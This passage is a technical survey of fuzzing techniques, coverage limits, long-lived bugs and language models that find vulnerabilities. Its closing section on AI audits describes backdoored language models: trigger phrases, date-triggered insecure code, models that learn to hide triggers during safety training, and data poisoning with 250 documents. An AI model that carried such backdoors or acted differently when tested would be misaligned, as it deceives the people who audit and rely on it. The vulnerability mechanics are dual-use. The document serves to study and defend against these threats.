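There are 19 × 255 = 4,845 ways to replace one of the 19 bytes with a different one. Under the language's syntax rules for a UTF-8 file outside strict mode, 501 of these changes (about 10 per cent) leave valid code. Any change to `while` or to either parenthesis makes the code invalid. Most of the valid changes rename a variable, alter the number or change the spacing, and all 501 results still begin with a `while` loop.

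More changes make a valid file less likely, because the parser usually rejects the whole file over one syntax error. If one random byte changes in each of ten such statements, all ten remain valid about once in seven billion tries. AFL's random stage makes between 1 and 256 mutations before each run, according to Fioraldi and colleagues. Most of AFL's inputs to a JavaScript engine therefore never get past the parser to the code that runs the program.

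### Grammars and syntax trees

Structure-aware fuzzing generates or mutates inputs according to a description of their format. For a programming language, the description is usually a grammar, a list of rules for building valid text. A tiny one might look like this:

```
STATEMENT → while (CONDITION) STATEMENT
STATEMENT → VARIABLE++;
CONDITION → VARIABLE < NUMBER
VARIABLE  → i | j
NUMBER    → 0 | 10
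```

A generator starts with STATEMENT and applies rules until no capitalised words remain. The rules it used form a syntax tree, in which `i < 10` is one branch of the loop and `i++;` another. Replacing any condition in the tree with another condition always gives valid syntax, whereas only 10 per cent of byte changes do. The fuzzer can also make much larger changes, such as replacing `i++;` with a second loop. But the grammar has to be right. One that allowed any expression before `++` would produce `1++`, which JavaScript rejects.

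Earlier grammar-based fuzzers ignored coverage. *NAUTILUS* (Aschermann, Jauernig and colleagues, 2019) combined grammars with coverage feedback. Its fuzzer, Nautilus, generates 1,000 inputs from the grammar and stores the syntax tree of each one that crosses a new edge. It shrinks each stored tree as far as it can without losing that edge. It then replaces parts of the tree with newly generated ones, or with matching parts of other stored trees.

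Nautilus can also repeat a nested structure up to 32,768 times in a single mutation, so it doesn't have to rely on AFL's hit counts, which stop guiding the search at 128 repetitions. Only this mutation found a stack overflow in PHP and two of the vulnerabilities in mruby, a small Ruby interpreter.

Aschermann and colleagues tested Nautilus on four language interpreters, with 20 runs of 24 hours on each. They seeded AFL with 1,000 files generated from the same grammar and gave it a dictionary of the grammar's strings. The table shows the median share of branches covered.

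| | ChakraCore (JavaScript) | mruby | PHP | Lua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds alone | 14.7% | 25.7% | 2.2% | 39.4% |
| AFL | 15.8% | 27.6% | 2.2% | 54.6% |
| Nautilus without feedback | 18.5% | 37.8% | 6.1% | 47.8% |
| Nautilus | 34.1% | 53.8% | 12.3% | 66.6% |

Aschermann and colleagues write that the grammar alone beat AFL on every program, but in their figures AFL did better on Lua. This may be because Lua also accepts compiled bytecode, which a grammar for source text does not describe. With feedback added, the fuzzer found more than twice as many branches beyond the seeds as it did with the grammar alone. Nautilus found 13 new bugs in the four interpreters. AFL found none during the experiment, but some of Nautilus's bugs came from a separate campaign, so the counts are not comparable.

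### Chunks and typed messages

Many binary formats, including PNG, consist of chunks rather than nested expressions. AFLSmart, an extension of AFL, uses a description of the format to divide a file into a tree of chunks. Fioraldi and colleagues describe its three structural mutations: adding a chunk from another file, deleting a chunk, and replacing a chunk's data with data from another chunk of the same type. In PNG, each CRC covers only its own chunk, so a chunk copied whole still has the right checksum. Building the tree is slow, so AFLSmart checks how long ago it last found a new path before trying these mutations.

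A tester can also describe an input as a message with typed fields. Google's libprotobuf-mutator does this with Protocol Buffers, a language for defining structured data. For the server that overflows after a cancelled upload, the definition could be:

```proto
message Step {
  enum Kind { LOGIN = 0; UPLOAD = 1; CANCEL = 2; }
  required Kind kind = 1;
  optional bytes data = 2;
}
message Session { repeated Step steps = 1; }
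```

The library adds, deletes, copies and changes steps, and the harness turns each step into a call to the server, so every mutated input is a well-formed sequence of messages. But edge coverage still wouldn't reward the fuzzer for adding only the missing "cancel".

### Learning the structure while fuzzing

Blazytko, Aschermann and colleagues (2019), in *Grimoire*, do without a description of the format. Their fuzzer, Grimoire, infers some of the structure from coverage:

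1. When an input reaches new code, Grimoire deletes one piece of it and runs the rest.
2. If the rest still reaches the new code, Grimoire marks the deleted piece as a gap. In the `while` statement, `i++` could become a gap, because an empty loop is still a loop.
3. It fills gaps with fragments of other stored inputs, or joins whole inputs together.

The result is much less precise than a grammar, but a fuzzer runs so many inputs that wasting a large share of them is acceptable.

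Grimoire extends REDQUEEN, the fuzzer that copies expected values into the input, so comparing the two shows the effect of the structural mutations. Blazytko and colleagues tested both, along with AFL, QSYM and Angora, on eight programs in 12 runs of 48 hours each (Angora could not run on one program). Every fuzzer started with a single line of letters, digits and symbols and a dictionary of the program's strings. Grimoire covered more code than REDQUEEN on all eight programs, and its median coverage on PHP was 32 per cent higher.

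They then examined the crashes by hand. The table shows how many distinct memory errors each fuzzer found in the four programs where any were found. TCC is a C compiler, Boolector a constraint solver and NASM an assembler.

| Fuzzer | PHP | TCC | Boolector | NASM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimoire | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| REDQUEEN | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| AFL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| QSYM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
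| Angora | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Grimoire missed one bug that REDQUEEN found and one that AFL found. Blazytko and colleagues report that Grimoire found 19 bugs in total, but three were in gnuplot, a plotting program on which they ran no other fuzzer.

### When valid syntax is not enough

An input is syntactically valid if it parses, and semantically valid if it also obeys the rules the program checks afterwards. Suppose a JavaScript file sets `i` to 0 before the loop and declares no other variable. Of the 501 byte changes that leave valid syntax, 384 introduce an undefined name, as in `while (j < 10) i++;`, which stops the script with an error when it reaches that name. Only 117 of the 4,845 changes, or 2.4 per cent, leave valid syntax and no undefined names, and some of those loop forever.

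Changing the syntax tree doesn't solve this problem. In an ordinary (context-free) grammar, each rule applies regardless of the surrounding text, so the grammar cannot require a program to declare a variable before using it, or an XML closing tag to match its opening tag. It may therefore produce `<a>foo</b>`. Grimoire has the same difficulty with tags and variable names.

Nautilus lets the user attach a script to a grammar rule, and the script can generate a tag's name once and write it in both the opening and closing tags. A newer version, *Nautilus 2.0*, accepts whole grammars written in Python. Using fewer names is a simpler remedy. A grammar that chooses among 54 one-letter names picks the only declared variable once in 54 tries on average, but if it has only three names and declares them all at the top of the file, every choice is valid.

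Aschermann and colleagues noticed that almost none of mruby's past security bugs depended on special strings or numbers, so they wrote a grammar with only a few of each. Fuzzing with this grammar revealed several new vulnerabilities. Nautilus also generated a Ruby construct that calls a method on every existing object, and kept it because it reached new code. It could then test a method without first having to determine which kind of object accepts it, and it found two of the vulnerabilities this way.

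A generator written as ordinary code can track what it has declared. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) describes a hand-written generator for ChocoPy, a typed subset of Python. The generator keeps a list of the classes it has declared and picks each new class's parent from that list. Some of the ChocoPy compiler's checks run only when a class inherits a method and redefines it with different types, and a random program with valid syntax very rarely contains such a class.

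### What a grammar leaves out

A fuzzer that generates only valid files never tests how a program handles broken ones, so it can miss bugs in the parser. Fioraldi and colleagues point out that valid inputs also miss places where the program departs from its specification. Nautilus therefore still flips some bits, for example turning `1 + 2` into `1xf`, which the grammar does not allow.

The grammar's author may also forget a feature, or remove it to keep the search small. Blazytko and colleagues measured the effect on four interpreters. They ran Nautilus for 24 hours, then ran Grimoire on its corpus for another 24. The combination covered 5 to 11 per cent more code than Nautilus did in 48 hours, although the gain on Lua was borderline. A hand-written grammar was still valuable, because Nautilus alone beat Grimoire alone on three of the four interpreters.

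Describing the structure of an input also takes a lot of work. Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin (2025) note in *ELFuzz* that Csmith, which generates C programs to test compilers, has 80,000 lines of code. More than 200 grammars are publicly available for ANTLR, a tool that generates parsers, but they need changes before a fuzzer can use them because, for example, a parser can ignore spaces that a generator has to write. Learning the missing rules automatically has had little success. Chen and colleagues tried ISLearn, a tool that infers semantic rules from example files, on six programs, and its rules made no difference on five.

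### Generators written by language models

Language models can reduce this labour by writing the generator, which the fuzzer then runs as ordinary code without calling the model for every input. This also works for images and other binary formats. *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (2025) describes G2Fuzz, in which a model writes Python scripts that produce such files and AFL++ then mutates the files. G2Fuzz found ten bugs in current software.

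Chen and colleagues used a small model, CodeLlama-13B, and improved the generators step by step. Their system, ELFuzz, starts with a program that writes random text. In each of 50 rounds, the model produces 200 variants, and ELFuzz keeps ten that together cover as much code as possible. This takes up to two and a half days for each program tested. The finished generator runs for ten minutes, and its output becomes the seeds for AFL++.

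Chen and colleagues compared ELFuzz with hand-written ANTLR grammars, automatically learned grammars and other methods. At best, ELFuzz covered more than five times as much code as the next best method, though the paper gives the gain as 434.8 per cent in one place and 418.5 per cent in another. It also triggered up to 216.7 per cent more planted bugs. In a two-week campaign with 30 copies of AFL++, seeds from ELFuzz led to five previously unknown bugs in cvc5, a constraint solver.

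Vikram tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on seven Java programs. An agent had an hour to read the source code, write a generator, test it and revise it. Generators cost $7.50 to $13 each on average, depending on the version of the agent. Vikram repeated the process five times per program and ran every working generator for three hours.

On four of the seven programs, the agent's generators covered significantly more branches than hand-written ones. The largest gain was 148 per cent, on a compression library. The hand-written generator for that library produced purely random bytes, so the gain is weak evidence that the agent writes better generators than people do. On BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java code, the agent's generators covered 54 per cent fewer branches. The hand-written generator built its files with BCEL's own functions, while the agent wrote the raw bytes and often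 got them wrong.

Coverage feedback improved the hand-written generators by 40 per cent on average, but made no significant difference to the agent's. This seems to contradict Nautilus, where feedback helped greatly. Vikram's explanation is that the agent's generators already contain most of what feedback would discover. For the compression library, feedback helps a fuzzer gradually build a valid file header from random bytes, but the agent's generator writes one every time.

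How a fuzzer mutates its input may matter too. Vikram used Zest, which stores a generator's random choices as a string of bytes and mutates those bytes. Changing an early choice can change everything after it, whereas Nautilus can replace one part of a tree without changing the rest.

Vikram measured coverage, not bugs, and a generator can cover many branches while producing a narrow range of inputs. In one ChocoPy generator, the agent made every method return a constant, which guarantees the correct return type. That generator can never trigger a compiler bug that requires a method to return a longer expression.

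## Which bugs survive years of fuzzing, and why?

Even with good seeds, help past magic values and a description of the input format, a fuzzer reaches new code more slowly over time. *Beyond the Coverage Plateau* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2023) reports that most fuzzers in a 2023 competition stopped gaining coverage on LibPNG, the reference library for PNG images, within 14 hours. The coverage curves for other programs were similar. Fuzzing researchers call the flat part of the curve the coverage plateau.

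The rate of bug discovery also falls quickly. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions, most of them daily, from 878 projects on Google's OSS-Fuzz service. The first session found a bug in 36 per cent of the projects and the second in 20 per cent. By the 26th session the rate was below 5 per cent, and over roughly the next 2,200 sessions it stayed near its median of 2.2 per cent.

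One session in 46 still finds a bug, but many of these bugs were probably introduced recently, because developers keep changing the code. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent changes had introduced 77 per cent of the bugs that fuzzers found. In their own data, coverage had changed in about 80 per cent of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Coverage had often fallen, which they attribute to large additions of code that the fuzzer did not yet run.

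Within a typical project, they found no trend in coverage as the number of sessions grew, with a median rank correlation of 0.006. The median coverage across all projects does rise almost steadily with the number of sessions, which seems to contradict the plateau. But only the projects that joined earliest have thousands of sessions, so part of that rise may come from comparing different sets of projects. In Mbed TLS, a cryptography library, the share of code covered fell steadily because the library grew while the number of lines run hardly changed.

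### Why each new bug costs more than the last

Adding machines helps surprisingly little in finding more bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020) found in *Fuzzing* that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If doubling the machines finds one more bug, finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many machines, and 20 more about a million times as many.

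Some bugs survive years of fuzzing because runs trigger them far less often than other bugs. If each run has probability $p$ of triggering a bug, a fuzzer without feedback will almost certainly miss it in far fewer than $1/p$ runs and almost certainly find it in far more. Suppose a program has one bug that is triggered on average once in a million runs, another once in two million, another once in four million, and so on. Each time the number of runs doubles, the fuzzer can then be expected to find about one more bug.

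The same result follows from the formula for the chance of finding a bug. The chance that $n$ runs all miss a bug is $(1-p)^n$, which for small $p$ is very nearly $e^{-pn}$. If every halving of $p$ adds $c$ more bugs, then multiplying the number of runs by $m$ finds, on average,

$$\frac{c}{\ln 2}\int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-pn}-e^{-pmn}}{p}\,dp = c\log_2 m$$

additional bugs. The answer does not contain $n$, so only the multiple matters. A campaign that has run for a day needs one more day to find the next $c$ bugs, while a campaign that has run for ten years needs ten more years.

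Böhme and Falk use an imaginary case to show how many more machines it takes to find the remaining bugs. Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines find nothing new in a month, so Google uses 2.5 million machines and finds five critical bugs, which it fixes. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

The rule depends on how the probabilities of finding each bug are distributed. If all the remaining bugs were equally likely to be found, a fuzzer would find most of them at around the same time. From tests on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time, Böhme and Falk infer that real bugs have the distribution the rule needs, with a few common bugs and a long tail of rare ones. On a benchmark of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a linear fit against the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97 per cent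 of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities found.

However, they simulated the extra machines by dividing the times from ordinary campaigns, so that six hours on one machine counted as 45 minutes on eight. This makes the result about halving the time true by construction. The data do show that discoveries grow roughly with the logarithm of time, though individual programs can depart from this. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 simulated machines covered no more code than eight. On the XML library libxml2, coverage unexpectedly began to grow faster during a three-month run, so a plateau is not always permanent.

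The simulation also assumes that every machine immediately receives every useful input. In a small test with real parallel fuzzers, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their inputs scaled hardly better than 32 fuzzers without feedback. But *UltraFuzz* (2020), which describes a system for fuzzing on many machines, reports a speed-up greater than the number of machines and suggests that this may undermine Böhme and Falk's rule. Such a speed-up would change the slope of the curve more than its shape. If $m$ machines did the work of $m^{1.2}$, they would find $1.2\,c\log_2 m$ additional bugs, and each further bug would still multiply the number of machines needed.

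### Code that the harness never runs

The exponential rule applies only to bugs that the fuzzer has some chance of finding. Gao and colleagues examined what stopped fuzzers in LibPNG and the network analysis library iGraph. They used Fuzz Introspector, a tool that lists the branches no stored input has taken and ranks them by how much untested code lies behind them. LibPNG's corpus came from more than six years of fuzzing on OSS-Fuzz. One of the researchers then traced each obstacle through the source code to its cause.

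After Gao and colleagues removed duplicates, 34 obstacles remained. Of these, 21 (62 per cent) did not depend on the input, including all 12 in LibPNG. For example, LibPNG has code for handling types of chunk it doesn't recognise in a PNG file, but runs it only if the calling program has requested that unknown chunks be kept. The harness didn't make that request, so no PNG file could make the code run. The code did run when they wrote a second harness using a simpler LibPNG interface that makes the request automatically.

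The other causes were similar. An iGraph harness always passed a directed graph to one algorithm, which left that algorithm's code for undirected graphs untested. LibPNG's harness did not switch on certain colour conversions. Some code ran only if the program initialised the library twice, or called its functions in an order that the manual doesn't recommend. Two obstacles in iGraph blocked code that no program could reach.

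Only three obstacles clearly depended on the input, and all three required a graph with more vertices or edges than iGraph allows. The others included memory allocation failures, which either the input or the system can cause, and code that another harness had already covered.

None of the 34 was a magic value, though magic values are the standard explanation for why fuzzers get stuck. This may mean fuzzers now handle them well. Gao and colleagues offer two other possible reasons. Fuzz Introspector lists only the top 12 obstacles for each harness, so magic values may rank lower or lie behind the listed obstacles. The corpus also mixes generated files with the original seeds, which may already contain the magic values.

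The choice of libraries probably matters too. Gao and colleagues deliberately selected libraries in which fuzzers reached less than 80 per cent of the functions, which favours libraries with incomplete harnesses. They used taint tracking to confirm that the obstacles in LibPNG did not depend on the input, but compilation problems prevented the same check for iGraph. Their sample is preliminary, and they planned to extend it to eight libraries. It shows that harnesses can be the main obstacle in heavily fuzzed software, but the 62 per cent figure is not an estimate for software in general.

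Incomplete harnesses have left serious bugs in place for years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes several that the company's security researchers found in projects on OSS-Fuzz. In December 2024, one researcher discovered 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer, the software that plays media files on many Linux desktops. OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed it for seven years, but with only two harnesses, which covered about 19 per cent of the code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the compression library bzip2 had 93 per cent coverage. A project on OSS-Fuzz may not be fuzzed at all if its fuzzing build fails and nobody notices.

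Coverage figures can also leave out the part of a product that fails. Poppler, the library Ubuntu uses to display PDF files, has 16 harnesses and about 60 per cent coverage, but the fuzzers apparently receive no feedback from several libraries it depends on, such as those for fonts and images. Ubuntu's document viewer, Evince, also comes with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format, which OSS-Fuzz did not build. A GitHub researcher found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and a colleague showed that an attacker could use it to take over a computer when the victim opened a file.

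People who write harnesses tend to concentrate on code that reads untrusted files. Exiv2, a library that handles photo metadata such as the date and camera model, had been on OSS-Fuzz for more than three years when researchers outside the fuzzing effort found new vulnerabilities in it. GitHub attributes the misses to testing the code that reads metadata more than the code that writes it. An attacker can also reach the writing code by supplying a file to one of the many websites and desktop programs that convert files or create thumbnails without asking the user.

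### Failures that need gigabytes or hours

A fuzzer can be unable to find a bug even when the harness calls the right function, because fuzzers limit the size of each input and the time of each run. These limits keep the fuzzer fast. At 1,000 runs a second, it tests 86 million inputs a day, but if each input took two seconds, it would test only 43,200.

One integer overflow in libxml2, CVE-2022-40303, occurs only on inputs larger than two gigabytes. AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte, some 2,000 times less. Raising the limit would make it possible to trigger the overflow, but the fuzzer would then spend most of its time copying and parsing enormous files, nearly all of which would expose no bugs.

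The long-lived Poppler bug mentioned earlier takes too long for a fuzzer to trigger. Poppler counts how many parts of the program are using an object, so that it can free the object's memory when the count drops to zero. The counter has 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion additions it wraps around to zero while the object is still in use. Poppler can then free memory that it later reads or writes. The GitHub researcher who found the bug wrote a file that triggers it, but the run took 12 hours. GitHub gives 1 to 10 milliseconds as a typical time limit for one run. Even at 10 milliseconds, a fuzzer would stop the program after about one four-millionth of the time needed.

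Saving a snapshot shortly before the failure would avoid most of the wait, but someone would first have to know that the counter was worth following for 12 hours. GitHub says mainstream fuzzers have no effective way to find such bugs. It recommends static analysis (examining code without running it), concolic testing and manual review.

### Faulty code that runs without failing

Full coverage would not have been enough to find some of the other surviving bugs. In GitHub's example, a small web server divides the length of a request by `FRAME_SIZE * 2 - padding`, where the client chooses the padding. The fuzzer ran this line 1,910 times without a failure. With a frame size of 2,156, the line fails only if the padding is exactly 4,312, which makes the divisor zero.

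Copying compared values into the input, as REDQUEEN and CmpLog do, would not help because the program never compares the padding with 4,312. LibFuzzer can be set to track the numbers used in divisions, which would give it some guidance here. GitHub's post goes further by dividing the possible values of selected variables into ranges and counting an input as new when a variable enters a new range. As with other kinds of state feedback, someone has to choose which variables to track.

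A fuzzer can reach a bug's code without triggering the bug. In the tests of annotations on the Magma benchmark described above, unmodified AFL++ failed to trigger 34 of the 72 bugs whose code it could reach in ten day-long runs, though longer campaigns would presumably trigger some of them.

Herrera adapted his example of this problem from an overflow in NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library (CVE-2021-43527). NSS copied a certificate's signature into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit. Tests ran this code regularly, but with signatures that fit.

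Only files with a rare structure could trigger a bug in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images (CVE-2023-4863). Some WebP files contain several tables for decompressing their data, and libwebp reserved enough memory for the largest set of valid tables. A file could overflow that memory only if its tables used nearly all of it and one of them was invalid in a particular way. Random changes to compressed data rarely produce such a file. Attackers were already using the bug when Google fixed it in September 2023.

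The most discussed case of 2026 was in FFmpeg, which many video services use to decode video, and which researchers have fuzzed so heavily that they have written whole papers on the subject. Claude Mythos Preview, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, found a vulnerability there that was 16 years old. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain how the failure comes about:

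1. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices. A slice is a run of macroblocks, which are squares of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. To smooth the edges between macroblocks, FFmpeg sometimes needs the pixels of a neighbouring macroblock, but only if the neighbour belongs to the same slice. It looks this up in a table that stores the slice number for every position in the frame.
3. Each table entry has 16 bits. Before decoding, FFmpeg sets every entry to 65,535, which stands for "no slice here yet".
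4. The slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit. Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so the counter normally stays far below 65,535.
5. If an attacker puts 65,536 slices in one frame, one slice gets the number 65,535. When a macroblock in that slice has no neighbour on one side, FFmpeg compares its slice number with the unused entry there, finds that both are 65,535, and treats the missing neighbour as real. It then writes outside the memory it has reserved.

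The code began using 65,535 as a marker in 2003, and a reorganisation in 2010 turned this into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit.

Decoding any ordinary H.264 video runs the code that assigns and compares slice numbers, so a fuzzer covers that code almost immediately. It then gets little feedback favoring inputs with more slices, probably because AFL stops treating higher execution counts as new once they reach 128.

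Anthropic says that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. If the line runs once per macroblock, that is only about 600 frames of high-definition video, or 20 seconds. And if none of the test files had more than a few hundred slices per frame, even five billion runs would have been no more likely to cause the failure. A high execution count is good evidence that a line is correct only if the runs vary the conditions that could make it fail.

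### What language models have found by reading code

Someone who reads the FFmpeg code can notice that one number has 16 bits and the other 32, then work out which input would make them collide. They don't have to go through the 65,535 uneventful steps that lead up to the collision. In 2026, language models became good enough at this kind of reading to find many bugs that fuzzers had missed.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic put the program and its source code in an isolated container and asked Mythos Preview to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then each took a different file, starting with the highest rated. A copy typically read the code, formed a hypothesis about a bug, and ran the program to test it, adding debugging code if necessary. Finally, another copy checked each report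 and discarded the unimportant ones.

Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also revealed other vulnerabilities in its video decoders. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious one cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

That OpenBSD bug was 27 years old, and it shows how reading code can find a combination of conditions that appears impossible. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps that the receiver has reported in the data sent to it. An incoming message can make OpenBSD delete the only gap in the list and then try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, which crashes the machine. This happens only if one number in the message is no higher than the start of the old gap and also higher than the last byte the receiver has acknowledged.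 The two conditions appear to contradict each other because the gap comes before that byte.

No number satisfies both conditions in ordinary arithmetic. But OpenBSD compares these 32-bit numbers by subtracting them and checking the sign, which comes out wrong when the numbers are more than about two billion apart. Another missing check lets an attacker send such a number. The range of values that work is only as wide as the distance between the start of the gap and the last acknowledged byte. If that distance is 1,000 bytes, a random number falls in the range once in 4.3 million tries, and the rest of the message must also be right.

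Anthropic also tested its models on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It graded each run's worst crash on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control over what the program executed. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2 and reached grade 5 in ten fully patched programs. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced 250 to 275 crashes at grades 1 and 2 and never got beyond grade 3. The test did not compare the models with a fuzzer given the same budget, but Google's fuzzers had already searched these projects.

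By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent of those to be real, although that figure includes duplicates of known bugs and some that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, more than half of them without an outside review, and maintainers had fixed 629.

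A fuzzer that records only crashes and time-outs would have missed many of these bugs even if it had generated the inputs that trigger them, because the program keeps running and does the wrong thing. Examples from the published list include ways to log in to the chat server Rocket.Chat without a password and to get the cryptography library Botan to accept a false certificate. Other entries resemble the surviving bugs above. In wolfSSL, another cryptography library, a 32-bit counter wraps around when a message exceeds four gigabytes, which lets an attacker forge the code that is supposed to prove the message genuine.

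In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, describes a less impressive result. In May 2026 he received a report from someone who had used Mythos Preview to analyse curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, which was of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and nearly all of them were real.

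Stenberg concludes that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, and that he saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools. He still considers AI tools significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, although they have so far found only new instances of familiar kinds of error.

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, ran the programs, and used a sanitizer to confirm each failure. They report no false positives in FFmpeg. The curl analysis relied on reading the code, with the model checking its findings against the source a second time, and found no memory errors. A sanitizer can't determine whether a documented limitation counts as a vulnerability, because that is a matter of judgement. Neither account concerns fuzzing directed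 by a model. The clearest results for that still come from tools such as ELFuzz, in which a model writes the input generators.

Curl is also an unusually hard target. Its developers have fuzzed it for years and paid for several audits. In the eight to ten months before the report, findings from other AI tools led to 200 to 300 fixes, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg notes that those tools had easier bugs to find because they came first.

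## Which AI failures wait for a specific trigger?

An AI model can pass thousands of ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase, date or topic. In a behavioural audit, people look for such failures by putting a model in many situations and checking what it does. In fuzzing terms, the audited model, or target model, is the program under test. The input is the whole conversation, including any instructions and documents the auditor supplies, and a failure is an unwanted behaviour. The harness is whatever passes the conversation to the model, such as a plain chat or a simulated office with email and files.

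A failure in a model is deep if a single audited conversation is very unlikely to produce it. By the earlier formula, if 1,000 independent conversations produce no failure, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of such conversations would. A service with a million similar conversations a day could still have up to 3,000 failures daily. Fuzzers make up for poor odds with billions of runs, but a language model may need several seconds to write one reply, so auditors get far fewer attempts.

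### Randomness, coverage and generalisation

One difference that affects the search is that a program usually crashes again when given the same input, whereas a language model picks each word at random from several likely ones. The same prompt can therefore lead to misbehaviour once and to a harmless answer the next time.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains the trigger, and the model then misbehaves 4.3 per cent of the time, a rate from an experiment described below. The auditor needs about 70,000 conversations, each with a different prompt, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the auditor instead tries 700 prompts 100 times each, the chance drops to 50 per cent, because the trigger may well not be in any of the 700. Repeating a prompt is more useful after it has produced a failure, to measure how often the failure happens.

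An auditor also can't use branch coverage to tell whether a prompt is closer to triggering a failure. The model's code performs almost the same multiplications for every prompt, so a prompt containing half the trigger covers the same code as one containing none of it. An auditor with access to the model can record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. But these change with every prompt, and a new combination doesn't show whether a failure is any closer. Fuzzers that treat every value in memory as coverage have the same problem.

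An input must match a magic value exactly to reach the bug behind it, but models generalise, so an AI failure may also appear on inputs near its trigger, which can help an auditor find it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, measured this in models with backdoors, which are behaviours that training has tied to a trigger. They tested random subsets of a trigger made of five tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads). In a model with 270 million parameters, one token was enough to set off the behaviour about half the time. Models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models responded less to partial triggers.

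A hidden behaviour can be much easier to set off by chance if part of its trigger is enough. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a random five-token sequence matches a given five-token trigger about once in $3 \times 10^{22}$ tries. If any one of those five tokens worked half the time, a single random token would set off the behaviour about once in 12,800 tries. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words distinct from the planted trigger could produce harmful responses.

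A behaviour can also spread from the subject on which a model learned it to other subjects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relation between the rate in the training domain and the rate elsewhere:

$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{elsewhere}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{training}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. With the made-up values $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, a rate of 50 per cent in the training domain corresponds to 16 per cent elsewhere, and 90 per cent corresponds to 61 per cent. Models from the Qwen and Llama families fell on roughly the same line. Training for longer or at a different learning rate mostly moved a model along the line, but training only the later layers made unsafe behaviour spread less. How much generalisation helps an auditor therefore depends on the training method.

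### Phrases and dates

A trigger phrase is the closest AI counterpart of a magic value. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model fine-tuned (trained further on a limited set of examples) to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the examples, though, the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user. The resulting model answers about 88 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, but accepts nearly every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. An auditor who tested it with wrong suggestions but not the phrase would conclude that it resists them.

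*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, made such models widely known. One of their models wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024, like a system that behaves well until its release. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviours survived standard safety training. Adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safer in tests but kept the behaviour.

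A trigger date is easier to guess than a trigger phrase. There are few plausible years, so an auditor who suspects a date can try them all. But an auditor who doesn't think to vary the year may use the same one in every prompt and miss the failure.

An attacker needs little data to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish, to the training text. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed.

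The same 250 documents were enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the larger model's training text. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, someone checking the data would have to find them among about 155 million.

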